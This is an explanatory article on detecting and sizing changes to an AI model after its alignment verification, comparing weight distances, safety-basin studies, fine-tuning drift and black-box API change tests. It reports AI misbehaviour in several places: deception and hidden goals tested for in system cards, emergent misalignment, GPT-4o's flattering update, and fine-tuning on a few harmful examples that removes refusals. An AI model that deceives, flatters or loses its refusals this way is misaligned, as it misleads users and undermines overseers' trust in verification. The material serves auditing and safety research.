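# Measuring how far an AI model has changed since its last alignment verification

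## What does an alignment verdict cover, and what can change after it is given?

An AI model is usually called aligned when it acts on the aims its developers and users intend and has no harmful aims of its own. Developers test for this before release by putting the model through staged situations, reading what it writes, and sometimes inspecting its internal workings. They then give a verdict, such as that the model does not pursue harmful aims under stated conditions. The model keeps changing afterward, as its developer trains it further or a customer adapts it to a particular job, so the people who rely on the verdict need to know whether it still applies.

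Repeating the whole verification after every change would be safest, but it takes a lot of work. For the alignment assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a large language model, experts reviewed hundreds of transcripts by hand. The company also generated tens of thousands more for targeted tests and had software screen 15% of the transcripts from one stage of training. With a measure of how far a model has changed, developers could compare the new version with the one that passed and test again only if the difference is large enough or of a worrying kind.

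### One checkpoint, one configuration, some conditions

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights, and developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints or snapshots. A verdict applies to the checkpoint that the testers examined, called the verified checkpoint. Testers sometimes receive a different version from the public. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the evaluation organisation METR tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. For Opus 5, Anthropic states that its evaluations used the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise.

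A model's behavior also depends on its deployment configuration: the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), the tools the model may call, the scaffolding (the program that feeds it tasks and carries out its actions), memory, document retrieval, filters and sampling settings. The same weights can therefore produce quite different systems. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share their weights, but Fable has additional classifiers that detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that Fable therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos scores far higher. Anthropic also found that the shared model had become worse in places at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and it largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of its chat service.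 Developers who call the same weights without that prompt presumably don't get the fix.

An alignment verdict also depends on the conditions the testers tried. Anthropic tested Opus 5 for hidden goals, deception, excessive deference to users and willingness to undermine safeguards, among other things, under a variety of scaffolds and system prompts. The assessment did not focus on differences caused by changes to Anthropic's apps. Anthropic had another of its models review a draft of the assessment, and the review flagged thin coverage of settings where several AI agents work together. Anthropic plans to add such settings in future. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the company's methods as fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, and acknowledges that each has limitations.

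*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) formally defines the narrowest kind of verdict. Let O be a set of undesirable pairs (x, y), where x is a prompt and y is a response the model should not give. A model f is statically aligned with respect to O if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O. The definition does not cover the aims behind the responses. O may also be infinite, and testers can check only a finite part of it.

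Reliability research offers an example of how explicit a verdict could be. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sketches a claim about a customer-support assistant: accept this version for billing disputes only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%, for a stated period and within stated limits on change. Zhao leaves safety to separate arguments. Alignment verdicts are less explicit, and Anthropic's overall conclusion on Opus 5 is that alignment risk is "very low", with no probability or expiry date. Even a verdict like this may claim too much, which leaves it open to doubt on the day it is given, before anything has changed. The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's assessment of that earlier model claimed too much, partly because the AI graders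 came largely from the same family as the model they graded.

### A model that changes twice

Suppose a developer verifies a support assistant in January. The testers find no sign of harmful aims in a checkpoint that runs with a fixed system prompt, a search tool and no memory between conversations. In March the developer trains the model further on customer data (fine-tuning). In May it adds persistent memory, which lets the model write notes in one conversation and see them in later ones. By June both the weights and the configuration in use differ from those the January verdict covered.

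The March update is most likely supervised fine-tuning. The dataset pairs prompts with the answers the developer wants, and a loss function L measures how improbable those answers are under the model. Each training step changes the weights θ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss: θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where α sets the size of the step. Nothing in the formula limits the effect to the subject of the data. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that an update for one narrow task may change which requests a model refuses elsewhere.

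In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers rather than imitating examples. A scoring program or a person rates the answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This includes behaviour that earned its rating in a way nobody foresaw.

Many developers fine-tune by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction to it, W′ = W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Training these few parameters can still change every weight in W, because the product BA has an entry for every position. B and A form an adapter, a small separate file that an operator can load, remove or merge with others. Merging adapters may break the assumptions under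 which testers evaluated each one.

Quantization rounds a model's weights to a coarser scale to save memory. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so almost every weight shifts slightly, although nobody intends the behaviour to change. Customers often cannot tell whether a model has been quantized. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) surveyed nine companies that offer their own models through an API (an interface that lets other programs send prompts) and seven that host models from several developers. Only one of the seven hosts disclosed the precision at which it ran each model.

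A provider can also replace the model entirely and keep the name. According to release notes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the system behind the name "deepseek-chat" changed across ten releases in nineteen months, and customers could use that name throughout. All nine providers in the survey also offered dated or versioned names, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the published safety evaluation. One rater did the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author audited the evidence. The finding covers only what outsiders can check, and a provider may keep good records internally.

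The May change does not alter the model's weights. For updates of this kind, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing the complete configuration that will be deployed, including retained memory and the rules for using tools, because these can change behaviour on their own. Adding a safeguard can also change behaviour. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 with a safeguard that hands some requests to Opus 4.8, the combination scored slightly worse on some dimensions of alignment than Opus 5 alone. Anthropic still judged the combination safer because the older model is less capable.

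### Weights, activations and outputs

An auditor can compare the January and March models at three stages of the computation. The model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer combines its input with the weights to produce a vector of numbers called activations. The vector for a given input is the model's representation of that input at that layer. The final layer turns its activations into a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities form the output distribution, written p(y | x) for a continuation y of a prompt x. The software draws the visible text from this distribution.

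Comparing weights requires both models' weight files. Simple subtraction also requires the models to have the same architecture, so that each number in one has a counterpart in the other. A big advantage of comparing weights is that it needs no prompts, so the auditor does not have to guess where the model may have changed. Comparing activations means running both models on the same inputs and recording their internal activity. This also requires the weights, or an operator willing to do the recording.

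Comparing outputs requires the least access, because anyone who can send prompts to both versions can do it. But each reply is only one sample from the model's output distribution, and two samples from an unchanged model often differ. To compare the distributions, an auditor needs either the output probabilities, which a provider may withhold, or many samples. Outputs are often all that outsiders can compare. Abraham and Bucknall left weight changes out of their survey because providers of closed models give no access to weights.

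The same weights and the same full input produce the same activations and output distribution, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Matching outputs don't prove that the weights match, because two different sets of weights can give identical outputs on every prompt an auditor tries. The full input includes whatever the configuration inserts, such as the contents of the assistant's memory. The weight difference between the March and May assistants is exactly zero. Their outputs will also match on test prompts sent with an empty memory, so the change shows only when the memory contains something.

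### Detecting, sizing and describing a change

Detecting a change means establishing that two versions of a model are not identical. Anyone who holds the files can do this easily by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from the whole file. If a single bit differs, the hash will, for all practical purposes, differ too. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with such a hash, so an evaluator who wrote it down can later check that the model is bit-for-bit the one tested. But a mismatch does not show how large the change was, since one altered digit and a complete retraining both cause one.

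Sizing puts a number on the change, such as the distance between two sets of weights or the average divergence between two output distributions. A divergence of 0.05 means little until the auditor knows how much a harmless update usually produces, or how much two runs of the same model produce. The reference version also has to stay fixed. If the developer compares each month's version only with the previous month's, a long series of small steps can carry the model far from the January version without any one of them attracting notice. The measurement method has to stay fixed too, since, as Zhao points out, a new grader or scoring guide can change the result when the service has not changed. Any threshold requires sizing, including a legal threshold for treating a modified model as a new one.

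Describing a change means stating what is different, for example that the March model now agrees with customers who claim refunds they are not owed. Researchers call the search for such descriptions model diffing. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compare it to the version-control tools that let programmers review the lines that changed instead of rereading the whole program. They point out that ordinary behavioural tests require the tester to know what to look for. They suggest, hypothetically, that diffing could have flagged the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o before it reached the public, but nobody ran the comparison in time.

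### Numbers, text and values

These methods all return numbers, text or features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to a recognisable concept. The January verdict was about the model's values, meaning what it tries to bring about and what it would do outside staged tests. The size of a measured change does not necessarily match the size of the change in values. Quantization shifts nearly every weight but may leave the model's aims unchanged. The March fine-tuning may change the tone and vocabulary of almost every reply, a large divergence by any count of words, without affecting anything the testers cared about in January. Fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data can look like a minor update but sometimes produces broad harmful behaviour, known as emergent misalignment.

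Bakman and colleagues prove that passing a fixed set of tests, however large, gives no guarantee about the model after even one more training step on harmless data. Their proof shows that such fragile models can exist, and they deliberately built some in their experiments. How often ordinary training produces them would have to be measured separately.

An earlier verdict can still be relevant to a changed model, even though it guarantees nothing about it. If the weights and configuration are identical to January's, the verdict still applies to the conditions it covered, with the same uncertainty as before. Once either has changed, the developer has to justify any further use of the old evidence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) proposes a workable rule for evaluations in general: after an update, evaluators must reassess the parts of the evaluation whose object, conditions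 or assumptions have changed, and evidence about an earlier model does not apply by default. For the support assistant in June, the developer could reuse January's task definitions and scoring rules but would need new evidence for any claim about what the assistant does.

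## How much does the distance between two sets of weights reveal?

The developer of the support assistant holds two weight files, one from January and one from March. Both models have the same architecture, so an auditor can subtract the January weights from the March weights to get the update, Δθ = θ_March − θ_January. The update contains as many numbers as the model has weights, often billions, so the auditor has to summarise it. Researchers use several summaries, and the choice of summary can change which of two updates ranks as larger.

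### Ways to measure the difference

In the table below, W is one weight matrix, ΔW is the change in it, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

| Measure | Formula | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the difference | ‖Δθ‖ | Straight-line distance between the two models |
| Relative norm per layer | ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ | Size of the change compared with the weights already in that layer |
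| Cosine | (Δθ · v) / (‖Δθ‖ ‖v‖) | How closely the update points along a reference direction v, from −1 to 1 |
| Rank | Number of non-zero singular values of ΔW | Number of independent directions in which the matrix changed |
| Sparsity | Share of zeros in Δθ | Share of weights that stayed exactly the same |
| Fisher-weighted distance | ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ | Approximate change in the output distribution on chosen prompts |

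Relative norms are useful because layers differ in scale. A change of norm 1 is 1% of a layer whose weights have norm 100, but half of a layer whose weights have norm 2. Rank and sparsity describe the structure of the update. A quantization update has sparsity close to zero and usually has full rank. A LoRA update with an inner dimension of 16 can have the same sparsity, but its rank is at most 16.

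A model's outputs respond strongly to some weight changes and hardly at all to others, and the Fisher information matrix F accounts for this. To compute F, the auditor takes the gradient of log π(y | x), the log-probability of output y given prompt x, with respect to the weights, multiplies it by its transpose, and averages the result over the model's outputs and a chosen set of prompts. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that for a small weight change Δθ, ½ΔθᵀFΔθ approximates the KL divergence between the old and new output distributions, a measure of how much they differ.

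Of the six measures, this one comes closest to measuring behaviour, but it loses the main advantage of comparing weights, which is that the auditor doesn't have to choose prompts. The full matrix for a model with 7 billion weights also has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so in practice the auditor has to approximate it.

### Two updates of the same length

The effect of a weight update depends on its direction as well as its length. Suppose a model has just read a harmful request, and its last step scores the token "Sure" as a possible first word of the reply. The score, or logit, is the dot product w · h, where w is a readout vector of weights and h is the activation vector, here of length 50. An update δ to the readout vector changes the logit by δ · h = ‖δ‖ ‖h‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the update and the activation.

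An update δ of norm 0.1 leaves the logit and probability of "Sure" unchanged if δ is orthogonal to h, with the other logits fixed. If δ is parallel to h, the logit rises by 0.1 × 50 = 5, which multiplies the odds of "Sure" by e⁵, or about 148, and raises a probability of 1% to 60%. A random δ of the same norm has very little effect. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with h is typically around 1/64, which shifts the logit by about 0.08 and the odds by about 8%.

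The orthogonal update is harmless only for this one activation. Another prompt produces another activation, and the same update may be parallel to it. So the auditor cannot work out the effect from δ alone.

The Fisher-weighted distance does separate the two updates. In this example F = p(1 − p)hhᵀ, where p is the probability of "Sure", so the orthogonal update gets a distance of zero. For the parallel update, starting from p = 1%, the formula gives 0.12 nats, but the actual KL divergence is 0.86. The approximation holds only when the output probabilities change little, and this update changes them a lot despite being small in weight space.

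### The safety basin

Random updates to whole models also have surprisingly little effect, up to a certain size. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna). They drew a random direction, scaled it in each layer to the norm of that layer's weights, and added α times the result to the weights, so an α of 0.1 means a relative norm of 10% in every layer. They then sent each model 80 harmful requests and searched the replies for refusal phrases.

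The models kept refusing while α was small, but past a certain strength, refusals fell almost all at once. Peng and colleagues called the region where refusals hold the safety basin. Scores on algebra, history and foreign policy questions changed more gradually. Outside the basin, a model could be unsafe but still fluent before it reached the point of producing gibberish. At α = −0.25, Llama 2 solved an arithmetic problem correctly and also began a tutorial on computer viruses. At α = +0.25, the same distance in the opposite direction, it still refused to write the tutorial.

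The width of the basin varies too. The 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight version. Removing the default system prompt lowered the average safety of the perturbed models, drastically for an early version of Mistral. A distance that is safe for one model and configuration may therefore be unsafe for a different model or configuration.

Peng and colleagues tried only a few random directions per model. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, used a statistical test to check how far such results generalise. For Qwen2.5-7B, they showed with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score intact at a noise level of 0.01. They then used optimisation to search for the most damaging change of the same length, and found that even a short move in that direction destroyed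 every capability they tested.

The basin's floor is flat partly because Chen and colleagues marked each answer as a pass or a fail. When they used scores based on the probability of the answer instead, the basin became a smooth slope. They argue that pass/fail scoring doesn't explain all of the flatness, since the perturbed models often reworded their answers and still got them right. Still, with pass/fail scoring, two models can pass the same refusal test when one is much closer to the basin's edge.

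### Fine-tuning moves in particular directions

Fine-tuning often damages a model's safety, even when the data are harmless, but it would pose little risk if it moved the weights in random directions. Springer and colleagues calculate that a random update in a space of n weights puts about d/n of its squared length into any fixed set of d directions. With 1,000 safety-sensitive directions among 7 billion weights, that is about one part in 7 million.

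Very little training on harmful data can make a model unsafe. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on ten harmful examples, and the share of 520 harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. They also plotted the model after each of five passes through 100 harmful examples. Each pass moved it further from its starting point, until it left the basin. When they added 100 safe examples to the harmful ones, the model stayed in the basin even after ten passes.

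Such small updates may be enough partly because the safety training itself changed the weights little. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found that safety training made a minimal change to the weights of the feed-forward layers. The change steered unsafe inputs into directions that those weights map to zero. They studied mainly small models trained on artificial data, with supporting tests on Llama models.

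Chen and colleagues compared three fine-tuning directions for Qwen2.5-7B after scaling them all to the same norm. The model tolerated movement toward an official fine-tuned version about as well as movement in a random direction. It tolerated less movement in the direction from a run on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. The third direction came from ten training steps on harmful data, and moving along it made safety collapse quickly while scores for maths, coding and general knowledge held up. An auditor who looked only at the norm would have rated all three the same.

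Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the direction in which a model's weights moved during training on harmless data. They built a "danger direction" by fine-tuning a model on unsafe answers and subtracting the original weights, and a "safety direction" in the same way from safety training. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary examples from the Dolly dataset. At each step t, they projected the total update onto each direction v, p(t) = Δθₜ · v/‖v‖, to measure how far the model had moved along it.

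Most of the drop in safety came after most of the drift. Early in training, the projection onto the danger direction rose from 0 to 6.0, while a safety score from a separate grading model fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The drift then slowed, but the score fell below 1.0. The danger projection also rose in Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and with a second dataset, although Llama 3.1's safety score declined more evenly on one of the two datasets. When the training data for Qwen3-8B increased from 3,000 to 50,000 examples, its final projection rose from about 8 to 12 and its final safety score fell from 3.8 to −0.3.

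These curves show only that drift and damage happen together. Wang and colleagues found better evidence in a second experiment. They scored each training example by the direction a single training step on it would push the model, ignoring the length of the step. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on groups of 1,000 Dolly examples. The model trained on the highest-risk group gave unsafe answers to 71.3% of harmful requests, compared with 2.6% for the lowest-risk group. When they included step length in the score, the gap between the two groups shrank from 69 percentage points to 13, and the score no longer ranked the groups in between correctly. They attribute this to examples with short answers, which tend to produce larger steps without doing more harm.

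Springer and colleagues propose a reason why harmless training would drift toward sensitive directions at all. The first training step may be orthogonal to them, but the gradient changes as the model moves, and the curvature of the loss can bend the path. They prove a result for models that meet three conditions:

- a skill such as refusing depends sharply on a small number of directions;
- the first gradient has almost no component along those directions;
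- the curvature of the new task's loss pushes the path into them.

Early in training, movement along the sensitive directions then grows at least as fast as t², where t is training time. Harm grows with the square of that movement, so at least as fast as t⁴. If training runs twice as long, the minimum harm is 16 times as large, while the total distance may only have doubled. The proof assumes that the original model was already optimal at the skill, though Springer and colleagues write that weaker assumptions would be enough. An auditor would have to check whether the three conditions hold for a particular model. If they do, a short distance early in a training run is poor evidence about what happens later in that run.

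### Does safety have directions of its own?

If safety occupied its own small set of directions (a subspace), an auditor could ignore the rest of the update and measure only the part inside it. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They subtracted each base model from its aligned version and extracted the strongest directions of the difference. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems or harmful answers and measured what share of each update lay within those directions.

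About the same share of the maths update and the harmful update lay inside the subspace. The subspace's directions still mattered for behaviour in both cases. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of each update inside the subspace, the maths update improved maths more, and the harmful update did more harm, than an equally large part in random directions would have.

They also tried to remove harm from a mixed update. Fine-tuning on 80% maths and 20% harmful data raised the maths accuracy of Qwen-2.5 7B from 74% to 81%, and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing the alignment directions from such updates reduced both gains. When they compared the main directions of each update directly, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most, more than the harmful update and the alignment training it undid.

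Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *AsFT*. In their experiments, moving Llama 2's weights along its alignment direction mostly preserved safety, while moving them in the direction of harmful fine-tuning quickly destroyed safety. During training, they penalized any part of the update outside the alignment direction. Across datasets with 0 to 20% harmful examples, models trained this way gave unsafe answers 4.1% of the time on average, compared with 21.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, with about the same accuracy on the intended task.

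This is good evidence that the penalty works as a defence, but weaker evidence that the alignment direction is useful to measure. Yang and colleagues point out that harmful updates are nearly orthogonal to it, with an average cosine of 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal, so this property does little to distinguish harmful updates from other updates.

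The two results are compatible, because a penalty can protect safety even if the directions it protects also serve other purposes. For an auditor, though, movement along a direction is a sign of lost safety only if learning maths does not cause the same movement. Ponkshe's findings also raise a problem for the danger direction of Wang and colleagues, which came from a fine-tuning run and may partly reflect what all fine-tuning has in common. A sensible check would be to compare the projection onto the danger direction with the projection onto the direction of a harmless run. Tracking the safety direction alone would be worse, because in Wang's experiments the projection onto it stayed near zero or went slightly negative while the safety score collapsed.

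These experiments all concern refusals and harmful answers. The January verdict also covered whether the assistant has harmful aims, but none of the experiments tested for directions that correspond to aims.

### Large distances with identical behaviour

Weight distance can also be large when the model's behaviour has not changed. The order of the hidden units within a layer is arbitrary, so swapping two units along with their outgoing weights leaves every output the same.

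Suppose a tiny network with one input x and two hidden units computes f(x) = 2φ(3x) + 5φ(−x), where φ is the function each unit applies. Its input weights are (3, −1) and its output weights are (2, 5). Swapping the units gives input weights (−1, 3) and output weights (5, 2), and f(x) = 5φ(−x) + 2φ(3x), which is the same function. The distance between the two sets of weights is √(16 + 16 + 9 + 9) ≈ 7.1, while the norm of the original weights is about 6.2. By this measure, the reordered network is further from the original than a network with every weight set to zero, which would output a constant.

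The same holds for large layers. Reordering the units with a permutation matrix P changes W to PW and the next matrix V to VPᵀ. Since PᵀP is the identity, the reordering cancels out. If the rows of W are roughly unrelated to each other and every unit moves, the relative norm of the change in W is about √2, or 141%.

Rescaling has a similar effect. In networks whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's output. Doubling B and halving A in a LoRA adapter also leaves the product BA unchanged. An auditor comparing two adapters should therefore compare their products BA rather than the separate A and B matrices stored in their files.

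Ordinary fine-tuning does not reorder units, because it starts from the existing weights and changes them gradually, so reordering is unlikely to be a problem for the January and March assistants. It matters when the auditor compares two models trained separately, or when a supplier has reordered the weights, perhaps to hide where the model came from. The auditor can search for the ordering that brings the two models closest together before subtracting, but this takes extra work and may not find the best match.

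### What an auditor can use weight distance for

A distance of exactly zero is the most reliable result, because any difference in behaviour must then come from the configuration, the hardware or random sampling. Unlike a hash comparison, subtraction works when the files differ only in format, and it shows where the weights changed. If the developer claims that the March update altered only certain layers, the auditor can check that the others are unchanged. If the developer claims to have used LoRA with an inner dimension of 16, an update of rank 300 in any matrix would contradict this. The singular vectors of the difference, which are its main input and output directions, can also give clues about what the update does.

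A small norm limits the effect of an update to a single layer. In the readout example, an update of norm 0.1 can shift the logit by at most 5 when the activation has length 50. But a shift of 5 was enough to raise the probability of "Sure" from 1% to 60%. In a full network, the limits multiply across layers and usually become too loose to be useful.

Weight distance is also a mediocre predictor of side effects. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small image classifier on a new task in many different ways and tested how well various measurements predicted how much of an old task it forgot. The sum of absolute weight changes explained about 34% of the variation. The Fisher-weighted distance and the spectral norm (the largest singular value of the update) each explained 58%, and KL divergence on the new task explained 96%. KL divergence's lead is less certain for language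 models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, and *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) often found a negative correlation on one of its two datasets.

For the March update, the developer could compare the relative norm of the change in each layer with those from earlier updates that it retested in full. An unusually large change, or a change in an unexpected layer, would be a good reason to test again. Ordinary-looking changes would not justify skipping the tests, since fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to break Llama 2's refusals.

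## How is a change in behaviour measured on a set of test prompts?

The developer can also send the January and March assistants the same fixed set of prompts, called a probe set, and measure how much their replies differ. Unlike a weight distance, this measures behaviour directly, but only on the prompts in the set.

### KL divergence and total variation

Let P(y | x) be the probability that the January model, the verified checkpoint, gives reply y to prompt x, and let Q(y | x) be the same probability for the March model. Two common measures of the difference on one prompt are:

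- KL divergence: KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y | x) ln [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)]
- Total variation distance: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y | x) − Q(y | x)|

Both sums run over every possible reply and equal zero when the two distributions are identical. The auditor computes the measure for each prompt and averages the results over the probe set.

Total variation runs from 0 to 1 and does not depend on the order of the models. It equals the largest change in probability for any kind of reply, so it can help turn a divergence into a limit on harm. If it is 0.01 on a prompt, no category of reply to that prompt, however defined, has become more than one percentage point more likely.

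KL divergence has no upper limit, and its value depends on which model comes first. Each reply is weighted by how often the first model gives it, so the measure responds strongly to replies the model has stopped giving if the January model comes first, and to replies it has started giving if the March model does. The table shows two changes, the first of which is the earlier readout example.

| Change between January and March | KL, January first | KL, March first | Total variation |
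|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" rises from 1% to 60% | 0.86 | 2.09 | 0.59 |
| A new reply rises from one in a million to 1% | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.010 |

An auditor looking for new harmful behaviour is more interested in changes like the second, but KL with the January model first barely rises for such a change. It therefore makes sense to compute KL in both orders. Shenfeld and colleagues put the original model first, while the new model comes first in the KL penalty that developers often add during reinforcement learning, so a figure from a training log may not be comparable with one from a paper.

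### Estimating the difference

These sums have too many terms to add up directly. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible replies of 50 tokens.

An auditor who can run both models can estimate KL from token probabilities. The January model writes a reply, and the auditor adds up the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens under each model. If the total is −42 under the January model and −45 under the March model, the difference is 3 nats. The average difference over many replies estimates KL(P ‖ Q). The difference can be negative for a single reply, so an estimate from a small sample may be far off. The estimate also tends to grow with the length of the replies, so the auditor should report the length or divide by it.

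An auditor who has only the text of the replies can sort them into categories and count them. Suppose the January assistant grants a refund in 50 of 1,000 replies, refuses in 900 and passes the customer to a person in 50, while the March assistant's counts are 150, 800 and 50. The total variation distance between the two category distributions is ½(0.10 + 0.10 + 0) = 0.10. Grouping replies into categories can hide differences but cannot create them, so the distance between the full distributions of replies is at least 0.10, apart from sampling error.

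Because of sampling error, the estimated distance is almost never zero, even for an unchanged model. The auditor therefore needs to know how large a distance chance alone would produce.

### Model Equality Testing

A two-sample test makes this comparison. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed one for customers who can only read the replies of a commercial API. It works as follows:

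1. Choose the prompts. For their main experiments, they took 25 random snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect an average of ten replies per prompt from the reference model and ten from the API. They limited replies to 50 tokens and set the temperature to 1, which leaves the model's probabilities as they are.
3. Compare each pair of replies to the same prompt with a string kernel, a function that scores how similar two texts are. Their kernel counts the positions at which both replies have the same token.
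4. Add the average similarity within the reference sample to the average similarity within the API sample, and subtract twice the average similarity between the two samples. The result is called the maximum mean discrepancy.
5. Shuffle the replies between the two samples many times, or draw new pairs of samples from the reference model, and recompute the discrepancy each time. The share of these results at least as large as the original is the p-value. A p-value below 5% counts as a difference.

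Suppose two replies from the same model match at 8 of 50 positions on average, and two replies from different models match at 5. The discrepancy is then 0.16 + 0.16 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.12. If the API were serving the reference model, all three averages would be about equal and the discrepancy would be close to zero.

The test works with few samples because the kernel counts the positions at which two replies match. A kernel that counted only identical replies would detect any difference given enough data, but ten long replies rarely include two that are identical. Counting matching positions can miss some differences, however. Suppose one model writes "lock the door" half the time and "open the window" the other half, while a second model writes "open the door" and "lock the window" half the time each. Both models use each word equally often at each position, so the discrepancy is zero although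 they never give the same instruction.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on five open models that they had altered by quantization or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. With ten samples per prompt, the test detected the alteration 77.4% of the time in the median case. It detected a reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit precision much less often.

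Llama 3 8B was also fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of computer code. The test detected this more than half the time after a single pass through the data, even though the test prompts were still Wikipedia snippets. So an outsider could probably notice the March update without knowing it concerned customer support.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (individual models offered by particular providers) at nine companies that hosted Llama models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights at 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The paper discloses that Liang, one of its co-authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

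### Cheaper tests

A single audit is cheap, but a customer has to repeat it to find out when a model changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) calculated that running this test every hour for a year would cost $146 per endpoint at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. They reduced the cost to 14 cents by reading probabilities instead of text. Their program sends the letter "x", requests one token and records the log-probabilities that the API returns for the most likely tokens. At each check, it does this ten times, averages the values for each token and measures how far the averages have moved. The p-value again comes from shuffling.

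This works because fine-tuning and quantization usually affect the whole network, so their effects show up on almost any prompt. The log-probabilities also contain more information than the one token the model outputs. The method detected changes as small as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

LoRA updates were harder to detect. One LoRA step moved the weights of a small Qwen model by a distance of 4.3 × 10⁻⁹, about 1/3,000 as far as one ordinary step. The bigger practical limit is access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, which offers models from many providers, returned them.

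In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a newer test that needs only text. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At temperature zero the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so tiny fluctuations in the computation decide between the tied tokens and the output varies. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. To find these prompts, they send many short inputs three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then record 50 answers to each chosen prompt as a reference and later compare a few new answers with these, using total variation.

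*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses the risk that a dishonest provider could recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. The auditor therefore sends the API ordinary user prompts, each only once, and generates 100 replies to each prompt with a local copy of the genuine model. The auditor scores each reply by how far down the genuine model's list of likely tokens its words tend to fall, then notes where the API's reply ranks among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so ranks that bunch together over 100 prompts, for example near the top, indicate that the models differ.

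The table compares the four tests. The detection score is the probability that a changed model looks more changed than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first two scores come from the same experiment on 290 altered versions of five small models. The third comes from nine models and a wider range of alterations, so it isn't strictly comparable to the first two.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests per check | Hourly checks for a year | Detection score |
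|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 10 for each of 25 prompts | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 10 for one prompt | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | Text at temperature zero | 3 for each of 5 prompts | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Rank-based uniformity | Text and a local copy of the genuine model | 1 for each of 100 prompts | Not reported | Not measured this way |

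For border inputs, the score was still 0.87 when the change was a single fine-tuning step.

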